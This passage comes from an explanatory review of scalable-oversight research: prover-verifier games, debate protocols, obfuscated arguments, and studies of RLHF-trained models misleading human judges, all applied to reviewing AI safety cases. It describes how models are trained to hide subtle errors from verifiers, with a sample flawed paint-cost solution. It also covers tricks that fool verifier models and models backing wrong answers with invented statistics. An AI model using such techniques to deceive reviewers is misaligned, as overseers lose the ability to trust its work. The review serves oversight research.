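                  + ½ · average of L( v(x, s(x)),  correct(x, s(x)) )

Prover's reward  =  ½ · average of r( v(x, h(x)),  correct(x, h(x)) )
                  + ½ · average of r( v(x, s(x)),  1 − correct(x, s(x)) )
```

The loss L is zero only when the score v equals the truth. The second input to the reward r is q, which is 1 when the solution suits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and 0 otherwise. The reward must be higher for any solution that suits the role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, it must increase with the score. The formula r = q(1 + v) meets both conditions. For example, it gives a sneaky prover a reward of 1.9 for a wrong solution that scores 0.9, 1 for a wrong solution that scores 0, and 0 for any correct solution.

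In a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, the verifier commits to a scoring rule, anticipating that the prover will see it and respond as well as it can, and no player can gain by changing strategy. Kirchner and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that a verifier and a helpful prover have completeness and soundness exactly when they belong to such an equilibrium.

One direction of the proof shows that no player can do better if the verifier gives 1 to the helpful prover's correct solutions and 0 to every wrong solution. The verifier's loss is already zero, and the helpful prover already has the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover scores 0 with any wrong solution and would earn less with a correct one.

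The converse is that both properties hold at any equilibrium where the verifier's loss is zero. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could gain by switching to a correct solution. If the verifier marked down one of the helpful prover's correct solutions, the verifier's loss would be above zero. If any wrong solution could score above zero, the sneaky prover would gain by submitting it. Each case contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium with zero loss.

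The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each problem has a single right answer, and whoever runs the game knows it.
- The prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, with no limit on its ability.
- Every problem has at least one correct and one wrong solution.
- The verifier's loss at equilibrium is zero.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models don't meet the theory's assumptions. The models' outputs are partly random, the models can't compute every function, and training may never reach the equilibrium.

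For a weak reviewer, the zero-loss assumption matters most, and the proof takes it as given. The assumption is harmless if the verifier can be any function, because one of those functions scores everything correctly, but such a verifier isn't weak. A weak verifier might be so limited that it has to give every solution the same score. If the helpful prover submits correct solutions and the sneaky prover submits wrong ones, this verifier minimizes squared error by scoring everything 0.5. No player can improve on this, so it is an equilibrium, yet the verifier is neither complete nor sound. Anil and colleagues explicitly assume that the rules available to the verifier include a complete and sound one. The theorems are therefore about how a reviewer who is capable of checking reliably arrives at a way to do so, and for AI safety cases that capability is in doubt.

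### Fixing the rule before seeing the case

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, in which the prover always argues for "yes". The versions differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the problem appears.

| Order of moves | What can happen at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| The verifier chooses its rule before it or the prover does anything else, and before the problem appears | The rule is complete and sound |
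| Both choose at once, and then the problem appears | The rule may be complete and sound, but the verifier may also ignore the prover altogether |
| The prover chooses, then the verifier, and then the problem appears | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
| The problem appears before the verifier chooses | The verifier adopts a rule that fits only that problem |

A prover that moves first does best by sending uninformative messages. The verifier will adapt to whatever the prover sends, so any informative message would help the verifier output "no" when that is correct. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

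For a regulator, committing first would mean setting the acceptance rule before seeing the safety case. Neither paper discusses regulators, so this is an extrapolation. In the cyber example, the rule could specify the score threshold, the minimum effort testers must put into drawing out the model's abilities, and the defeaters every case has to answer. A reviewer who reads a fluent case first may settle on a standard that the case happens to meet. In the game, a rule that the verifier chooses late is at least right about the current problem, because the verifier learns from the true answer. A regulator doesn't know the true answer, so a rule it chooses late might be wrong even about that one case. Setting the rule in advance also lets an honest developer know what to show. The American officials who held back models in June 2026 apparently could not tell developers this.

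If a published rule has a gap, a dishonest developer can target it, and Theorem 1 offers no protection because it covers only rules without gaps. A regulator could reduce this risk by committing to a procedure but randomizing its details. For example, it could announce that it will randomly draw 20 test tasks from a pool of 500 after the developer submits the case, so the developer wouldn't know in advance which tasks would be drawn.

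The rule would also have to be set early enough to affect how the system is built. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for justifying systems after development, whereas older industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. A developer that first learns the standard when the model is finished has little chance to change the design, so it has a strong incentive to adjust the argument instead.

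### Debate, and errors that nobody can find

A weak verifier can also get help from a second expert. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then judge which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each debater has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Experiments have found some evidence that debate helps weak judges, but the theoretical case for it is stronger.

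Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the opponent points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with 1,048,576 steps, the judge reads at most 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step and three give its two inputs and its output. A reviewer with this kind of help could reject a very long document after reading only the line the opponent disputed.

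The result assumes all-powerful debaters, so the opponent can always find the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this assumption fails in practice. In trials with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when both sides knew the conclusion was false. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

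Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number that the debaters can't factor. A quick test shows it is not prime. The dishonest debater nevertheless claims it has no factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. If the dishonest debater splits the range into a million intervals, almost all of the million claims are true, and a judge who checks a few of them will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

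Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could learn to distrust this trick, because factoring is known to be much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried by the physics questions in their trials, such as those about an iceberg or a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, every one of these questions allowed false arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater picks a plausible sub-claim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, assumes it is true, and repeats. After ten repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has assumed about five falsehoods, which is enough to support a false argument.

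A dishonest critic can also undermine a long, correct argument by insisting that it must contain an error somewhere, because the judge sees much the same thing as when an honest critic says this about a flawed argument. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in an individual claim, which is close to the 99.3% that Barrett and colleagues needed for each component of their cyber example. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debaters can't always solve this problem by writing everything out, because the version of an argument that a human can check may be impossibly long even when the AI's own version is short.

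### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the opponent an easier job. It no longer has to find the error, only to judge how likely each claim is to be true. A round works as follows:

1. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to them.
3. The prover picks a sub-claim to pursue and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
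4. The next round repeats this for the chosen sub-claim, until a human judges what is left.

The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, provided it correctly said whether the estimate was too high or too low. Before the final round, "error" means the gap between the estimator's probability for a claim and the probability implied by its later estimates for the claim's parts. Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false, neither side knows which, and the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1, and if the prover does the same inside that sub-claim, by at most 0.01. The prover therefore earns almost nothing by hiding an error that it can't locate either.

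This protection against false arguments holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, and the increase includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. That factor is 32,768 for five sub-claims and over a billion for ten, so the method suits arguments that split into a few sub-claims per round.

To win, an honest prover must be able to answer its own sub-claims correctly, and its argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ times ε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning that result would require discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all n of its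 sub-claims to be true has a ρ of n, because any single error overturns it. A prover with a correct answer still loses if it can only support that answer with an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, though for a developer with a safe system it would be a false rejection.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the mistake. The corrected version is dated July 2026, about a year after the paper first appeared.

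The same three researchers, with Brown-Cohen, then removed the restriction to averages in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In their protocol, the opponent wins at once if it shows that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise it picks a sub-claim at random, with weights that give at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one if the conclusion is false. Honesty is then the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers needs on the order of ρ to the power d questions for an argument with d levels.

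This limit makes a claim like "every hazard is under control" hard to check. Suppose a safety case lists 100 hazards, each with 100 separate conditions that must all hold for it to be under control. Here ρ is 100 and d is 2. Under the bound that Li and colleagues derive, a checker must examine at least 9,000 of the 10,000 conditions to be right 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. If two-thirds majorities were enough at both levels, about 47 random checks would give a 95% chance of exposing a false claim, but nobody would approve a system just because most of its hazards were under control. Backup safeguards don't help the checker. With three safeguards per hazard, any one of which is enough, ρ for the list of hazards is still 100, because all three safeguards against the same hazard might fail together.

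### How much of this applies to safety cases

A reviewer who knows little about hacking can confirm many flaws once someone points them out. If a critic produces a log of crashed test runs that the developer counted as failures, the reviewer can check it without knowing how to find such a log. This part of the theory applies well to safety cases, and it is a good reason to pay people to attack them.

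A safety case, however, usually has to show that something is absent. In the image task, a pair of coordinates proves that there is a blue plus, but a verifier would have to scan the whole image to be certain that there isn't one. Demonstrating a dangerous ability is like giving the coordinates, while an inability argument is like claiming that the image contains no plus. For frontier AI, nobody knows everything a verifier would have to check, because no one has a complete list of hazards.

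Some negative claims have short proofs. For example, mathematicians can show that a number has no factors other than 1 and itself without trying every possible factor. Their methods rest on theorems about numbers, and no comparable theorem links a model's test results to the absence of every other serious hazard. The reviewer therefore has to rely on critics who looked for hazards and found none, which is more reassuring the better those critics are at finding them. If there is a 20% chance that a case misses a serious hazard, and the critics would find such a hazard half the time, their failure to find one lowers the chance to 11%. If they would find it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 2.4%.

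Critics outside the company also have a handicap that the theory leaves out. In their proof for prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct an estimator that can query the prover's strategy, so the estimator can draw on everything the prover can do. The nearest equivalent in a safety review would be a critic with access to the developer's models, data and staff. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI have only part of that access.

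A developer can also mislead reviewers by selecting the evidence. The proofs about debate protocols assume that the argument ends in questions a human can answer correctly, whereas a safety case ends in experiments, and the developer chooses which to run and report. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of looking safe on any one set of tests. If the developer runs 20 independent sets and reports only the most favourable, there is an 88% chance that the reported result will be reassuring. A debate confined to the report would reveal no false step. Requiring developers to register their tests beforehand and report all the results would prevent this, provided someone could check that they ran no unregistered tests.

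In the game by Kirchner and colleagues, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, even when the reasoning is poor. But a safety case reviewer should reject a poor argument even if the system happens to be safe, because the same argument could be made for an unsafe one. Training a verifier on outcomes alone would teach it to accept some of these poor arguments.

Guarantees that hold on average are also less useful for a decision about one system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes debate as a training method and focuses on settings where a few bad actions can't cause severe harm. An occasional wrong judgement is tolerable in those settings, but not when deciding whether to approve a model that could kill thousands of people. Even for the lower-stakes settings, the paper describes it as unclear whether debate works when the debaters have limited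 computing power.

Finally, someone has to know the right answers to calculate the verifier's loss. Kirchner and colleagues chose school mathematics partly for that reason and left problems without known answers to future work. A regulator may never learn whether a system is as safe as its developer claims. Establishing with 95% confidence that a type of system meets the annual one-in-ten-million limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues would take about 30 million system-years without a catastrophe. Even a system a thousand times more dangerous than the limit would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year.

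## Experiments that train models to convince or fool a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proved what holds at an ideal equilibrium of the prover-verifier game, and also trained models to play it on grade-school maths problems. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, which is now several generations old.

### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard school-maths collection and split the combined set in half between the verifier and the prover, so that the two models never trained on the same problem.

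Each round first trains the verifier, a small language model, on pairs of solutions to the same problem. The verifier learns to score correct solutions higher than wrong ones. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, and half of them are correct. The verifier restarts from the same initial state every round, so only the mix of solutions it trains on changes.

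The prover, a larger model, then learns by reinforcement learning against that verifier. A prompt assigns it the helpful or the sneaky role at random. In the sneaky role, the prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer and warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and its reward depends on how each solution's score compares with the batch average. With invented scores, the rewards would look like this:

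| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| Correct | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Every solution that scores below average receives a reward of −1, whether or not it suits the prover's role. In the theory, a solution that suits the role always receives more than one that doesn't. But in this experiment, a sneaky prover receives −0.5 for a correct solution that scores 0.5 above average and −1 for a wrong one that scores below average. The reward therefore prioritizes being convincing over suiting the role.

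Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the role first, as the theory requires, and it worked worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions differed so much in style that the verifier could learn to judge the style and ignore the maths. A very small classifier could tell the two kinds of solution apart throughout training with this reward. Under the reward in the table, it could tell them apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round but did little better than guessing in the last. A human reviewer could similarly learn to distrust sloppy documents instead of bad arguments, and would then accept a bad argument in a tidy document.

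A round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The next verifier trains on a mix that includes those wrong solutions.

### What a sneaky solution looks like

In one problem, Tom and Jerry want to paint three rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet and split the cost. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. A sneaky solution from round 3 correctly adds the areas to get 1,150 and divides by 400, but it gives the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow correctly from that wrong number. The solution rounds up to 4 gallons because paint can only be bought in whole gallons, and it gets a total of $200, or $100 each. The correct answer is 3 gallons, or $75 each.

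A reader who follows the method but doesn't redo the division will find nothing wrong. Solutions from round 0 were much cruder. One adds 45 and 90 to get 110 and converts three hours into 150 minutes. But not all later solutions were subtle, and another from round 3 claims that November has 11 days.

Kirchner and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. The sneaky prover was confining its errors to fewer places, but a stronger checker could still find them.

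### How hard the verifiers became to fool

During training, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to catch up with the helpful one. That alone doesn't show that the verifier had improved, because both roles share one model and learning one may interfere with learning the other. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate, purely sneaky provers to attack the verifiers from each round. One attack used the reward in the table, another used the reward that puts the role first, and a third rewarded only a high score. Each attacker trained for up to 8,000 steps.

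| Size of the verifier relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Training was unstable and produced weak provers that wrote near-gibberish |
| One thousandth | Two of the three attacks kept working until round 4 |
| One hundredth | No attack worked after round 0 |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust from round to round |

"Size" here means the computing power used in a model's initial training. Kirchner and colleagues think that the smallest verifier may have been too limited to check anything, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

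If their explanation is right, a regulator choosing an AI model to review safety cases might do better with a somewhat weaker model from another source than with the developer's own. The developer's model may be more capable, but the developer can study its blind spots at length and so might find it easier to fool.

The verifier at one hundredth of the prover's size withstood every attack in the experiment, which is impressive, but this result is not a false acceptance rate. Two of the attacks counted as successful only if at least 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and these wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. An attacker that fooled the verifier with one solution in five could therefore still have counted as a failure, whereas a reviewer of safety cases fails by accepting a single persuasive but flawed document.

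Three attacks is also a very small sample, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports how often 13 simple tricks, such as adding gibberish or imitating a system prompt, fooled verifiers that mark maths answers. They fooled one trained verifier 7.7% of the time on average. Repeating the answer worked only 0.4% of the time, but adding an explanation to it worked 28.5% of the time, so anyone who had tested only repetition would have thought the verifier nearly perfect. The tricks fooled a second trained verifier 18.8% of the time on average, and one of them worked 35% of the time.

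### What people could judge in 45 seconds

In the main human study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements, more than 200 per person, and excluded four people whose results they could not distinguish from guessing. The contractors saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each stage of training and got no feedback on whether their judgements were right.

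As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) says the training "made the text easier for humans to evaluate", which is true of later rounds compared with earlier ones. But by the end, people did only about as well as they had on solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written maths. Overall, the training made the prover much better at maths without making its solutions harder to check.

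All the wrong solutions in the main study came from models that were trying to get the right answer, so it measures how well people catch honest mistakes rather than deception. It also reports accuracy, which combines the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, and so can be the same for two results that would be very different for a safety reviewer. A person who accepted 40% of the wrong solutions and all the correct ones would be 80% accurate, and so would a person who rejected every wrong solution and 40% of the correct ones.

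The evidence on deception comes from an earlier pilot with 10 people, who had one minute per solution. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions was fairly high at first and fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so the fall could reflect fatigue. They could also have improved with practice, in which case the true fall would be larger than measured. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, but their abstract reports the fall without that warning.

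If the fall is real, practice at fooling a small model also makes a prover better at fooling people. A dishonest developer could then refine a safety case against a cheap automated reviewer before any person saw it. The experiment had only ten people, who judged school maths in a fixed order, so it provides too little evidence to establish this effect or rule it out.

The verifier improved because it trained on many solutions with known answers, including the ones that had fooled its predecessors. The contractors had no such training, and their accuracy rose because the solutions became clearer. Whoever writes the solutions controls that kind of improvement. The study doesn't show whether people would also become harder to fool if they practised on flawed solutions and then learned what they had missed.

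The contractors had forty-five seconds, which is very little time even for school maths, while a regulator would have weeks. But everything the contractors needed to find the error was on the page, whereas a developer can withhold evidence from a regulator.

### The accuracy cost of legibility

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover solely to get the right answer. It became their most accurate prover, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People took longer to judge these solutions and judged them less accurately. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check would have been most useful.

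The prover trained for legibility was less accurate than this one, a loss known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of about 60% for the legible prover and 80% for the other, and call the gap huge. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes the loss as modest, but that seems too mild for Kim and Lee's figures, which imply that the legible prover makes about twice as many mistakes.

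One likely cause is that the verifier reads the same text the prover uses to work out the answer, so training the prover to write clearly also restricts how it can think. Another may be that one model plays both the helpful and sneaky roles. The helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, as the model became good at producing wrong answers in the sneaky role.

Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, only for correct answers, and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a verifier could check. They used small open models, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier, and tested them on 1,024 school-maths problems.

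| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The 22.3% is a less certain measure of the original method, because Kim and Lee changed the prompts, the learning algorithm and the verifier's loss, and gave the sneaky prover the right answer to speed up training. Their sneaky prover also stopped finding successful attacks. In round 4 it could not match the helpful prover's score in eight passes through the data, and they stopped there.

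They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and the one example they print suggests that an explanation that satisfies a trained verifier may still leave out what a person needs to see. A librarian lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds of training, the translator's explanation gives 3 × 42 = 126 and then the answer, 168, without showing the addition of 42 and 126. The sneaky version is the same except that it gives the answer as 126, so a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which is right.

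A safety case is more like the translator's text than the solver's, because someone usually writes it after the engineers have reached their conclusion. Developers can therefore write clearly about a system without making it less capable, but reviewers can infer little from clear writing about whether the conclusion is right. Kim and Lee's solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator had to present those answers clearly too. In the theoretical version of their game, the translator gets a higher reward for a more convincing presentation even when the answer is wrong. Their actual training partly corrected this by deducting points when a presentation of a wrong answer scored above average.

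More recent models show a similar tension without any training for or against legibility. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models on maths, science and logic questions. They gave a much weaker model the first part of each piece and measured how often it could finish the problem correctly. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker model less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model came second to last on this measure.

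Kimi-K2-Thinking is one exception to the pattern. It ranked third for accuracy and first for helping the weaker model, though its reasoning was long and repetitive. The study used only problems that all 12 models had solved, so it measures how easily a weak reader can follow good reasoning, which is only part of being able to catch bad reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found that the measure helped predict how well weak models could verify maths and logic, but was less useful for questions that depend on facts. They had to leave out the leading commercial models because the companies release only summaries of their reasoning, which are also all that outside reviewers can see without special access.

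### Harder problems

*FindTheFlaws* says that solutions will plausibly become harder for people to check as problems get harder. If so, it argues, researchers need to know whether the helpful prover is starting to rely on specious arguments. Nobody has yet repeated Kirchner and colleagues' human study on harder material, but several groups have tested models on harder material.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day tested the game on computer code. They took human-written Python solutions to programming problems and had a model insert a subtle bug into half of them. The typical bug changed only seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, and both trained for eight rounds. This verifier could ask questions before deciding, unlike the one in the maths experiment.

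The best set-ups raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. In one of these, the verifier questioned two provers that could not communicate. This set-up also had the fewest programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts. For safety reviews, this may matter more than average accuracy, because repeating a review won't catch a flaw that the reviewer misses every time.

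The 11% probably overstates the benefit of asking questions. The lone verifier initially rejected too much, and the training method made this worse because it used only cases the verifier had judged correctly. When Hammond and Adam-Day fixed the problem, the lone verifier became much more accurate while the average accuracy of the interactive set-ups changed little, so the gap must have narrowed. The fix also reduced persistent errors in every interactive set-up.

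They also ran a toy experiment in which the verifier had to decide whether two small networks of points had the same structure. The verifiers that could not solve the task alone gained the most from learning to question the prover. That is encouraging for reviewers with limited expertise, but this task has a neat questioning strategy that a verifier can discover, and a safety case may not have one.

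In advanced mathematics, much newer models still accept many flawed arguments. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) includes a test in which models judge proofs that other models wrote. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs. It also accepted 26.7% of the flawed ones, even though nobody had trained the models that wrote them to fool it. Several other models accepted flawed proofs more often.

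The model's success rate on flawed proofs fell to 55.1% when the graders also required it to identify the error. So it rejected roughly one in five flawed proofs without correctly explaining what was wrong. A regulator that did this would stop a flawed safety case the first time, but would lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) told one model to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions while a weaker model, the verifier, questioned it. Neither model had been trained for this task. A plain instruction to defend the wrong answer fooled the verifier in 6.1% of 198 runs, and a more strategic attack did so in 9.1%. These rates are lower than the 26.7%, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. Zhang and colleagues add that their figures don't limit how well other provers could do. Training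 is the obvious way to find a better prover, as Kirchner and colleagues show.

No people took part in that experiment, but Zhang and colleagues allowed for human error in their theory. In their protocol, a reviewer makes small checks one at a time and rejects the claim as soon as one fails. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give the reviewer more chances to reject a true one by mistake. Suppose a conference schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements, and a reviewer wrongly fails 1% of the requirements that are met. If the reviewer checks all 100, a schedule that meets every requirement has only a 37% chance of approval. A practical review would need a way to recheck a failed item before rejecting the whole case.

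### Training without known answers

Since Kirchner and colleagues published their work, other researchers have made some progress on training verifiers for problems without known answers, though not with sneaky provers.

When the correct answer to a problem is unknown, training often relies on a majority vote instead. The model solves the problem many times, and the training treats its most frequent answer as correct. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in this method, which it calls the consensus trap. Training on the majority answer makes the model's answers less varied. If the majority was wrong, the model becomes more confident in its mistake and soon stops producing the different answers that might expose it.

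Their remedy is to have one model alternate between solving problems and verifying solutions. The majority votes provide rough training data for the verifier, which learns to filter out majority answers that look wrong. The model's accuracy at verifying its own solutions rose from about 55% to over 85%, and its maths results were 4.7 to 5.9% better than those of other methods that don't use known answers.

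*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) starts with a small set of problems with known answers. A verifier learns from these, judges solutions to a much larger set of problems without known answers, and keeps only the judgements it is confident about. The solver then trains on the solutions that remain. Filtering by confidence could work well for honest mistakes, but it works poorly against deception, because a good sneaky prover produces wrong solutions that the verifier is confident are right.

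Pan and colleagues could also check that their verifier had improved, because mathematical benchmarks come with answers, even if the training doesn't use them. A regulator who trained an AI reviewer on past safety cases would have little except its own earlier decisions to use as answers, so the AI reviewer would learn to accept the kinds of flawed case the regulator had accepted before.

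## Experiments with people judging persuasive AI answers

Unlike the sneaky provers in the last section, which were trained to get wrong answers accepted, ordinary chatbots are trained to get human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to score well on those predictions. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, the training rewards the model for sounding right even when it is wrong. A developer that drafts a safety case with such a model could therefore produce a misleading document without intending to.

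*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem correctly, and could write and run their own tests.

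| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted ratings of general chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased the number of answers the models got right. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from how it presented wrong answers. With the first kind of reward, the readers misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers overall, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

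Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. In a pilot, students had mostly written two or three simple tests, and Wen and colleagues designed the reward to imitate this. After training, a wrong program could pass all three to five tests a student wrote for it, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. The code also became harder to read, so the students had to rely more on testing. In the reading task, the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently and supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations.

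The programming result is more worrying for safety reviews, because the students could check the code with their own tests, which the model had never seen. The model could still mislead them because its training rewarded passing easy tests and the students mostly wrote easy ones. A developer might similarly know what kinds of test a regulator tends to run. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often.

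These models had only 7 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not carry over to current models. Still, the increase for programs would matter to a regulator. If the hypothetical reviewers in the first section accepted 47.9% of flawed cases instead of 30%, the flawed share of their approvals would rise from 7.7% to 11.7%.

### One advocate or two

The evaluators in this study heard only one side, a setup researchers call consultancy. In most consultancy experiments, researchers assign the advocate to the wrong answer half the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person who must accept or reject a single model's answer is in a consultancy. So is a reviewer who has only the developer's safety case. In debate, a second advocate argues for the opposite answer.

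Many of the experiments use QuALITY, a collection of hard questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave people 90 seconds with a story and an argument for each answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, allowed more time and added counter-arguments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) hid the story from the judge, who saw only the arguments and short quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did the same with AI models making the arguments.

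In three other studies, the judge lacks knowledge or skill on some questions, rather than access to a document. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions about scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life.

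The table gives the percentage of correct judgements. Where the last column has two figures, the first is the judges' accuracy before hearing one advocate and the second is their accuracy before hearing two.

| Study | Judge | What the judge lacked | Task | One advocate | Two advocates | No advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, second study | People | Time with the story | Reading | Not tested | 72.2 | 74.8 (quotations only) |
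| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | Reading | 74 | 84 | Initial guesses near 50–50 |
| Khan and colleagues | People | The story | Reading | 78 | 88 | 60 |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | The story | Reading | 54 | 76 | 48 |
| Kenton and colleagues | Models | An article | Reading | Lower than with two | Highest, except for the weakest judge | Lower than with two |
| Kenton and colleagues | Models | Skill | Maths, logic, science | Lower than with two | About the same as with none | About the same as with two |
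| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | Knowledge | COVID-19 claims | 60.0 | 70.1 | 61.4 / 63.2 |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Knowledge | Science and technology | 48.8 | 57.6 | 51.3 / 41.3 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Some skill | Science and technology | 76.6 | 79.0 | 84.4 / 85.3 |

### When the judge lacks a document

Debate seems to work best when the judge can't see the story. Michael and colleagues recruited mostly college debaters as advocates, and the judges' accuracy in debates was 84%, not far below the estimated ceiling of 92.5%. A lone human advocate (a "consultant") for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, which is the closest result in the table to a false acceptance rate for a one-sided safety case. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the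 consultant.

GPT-4 was much less convincing. When it argued alone for the wrong answer, it deceived the judge only 13% of the time, and judges did no better with debates between two copies of it than with consultancies. Khan and colleagues got more convincing arguments from similar models by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive. In their tests with model judges, making a lone advocate more persuasive reduced the judge's accuracy, while making debaters more persuasive increased it.

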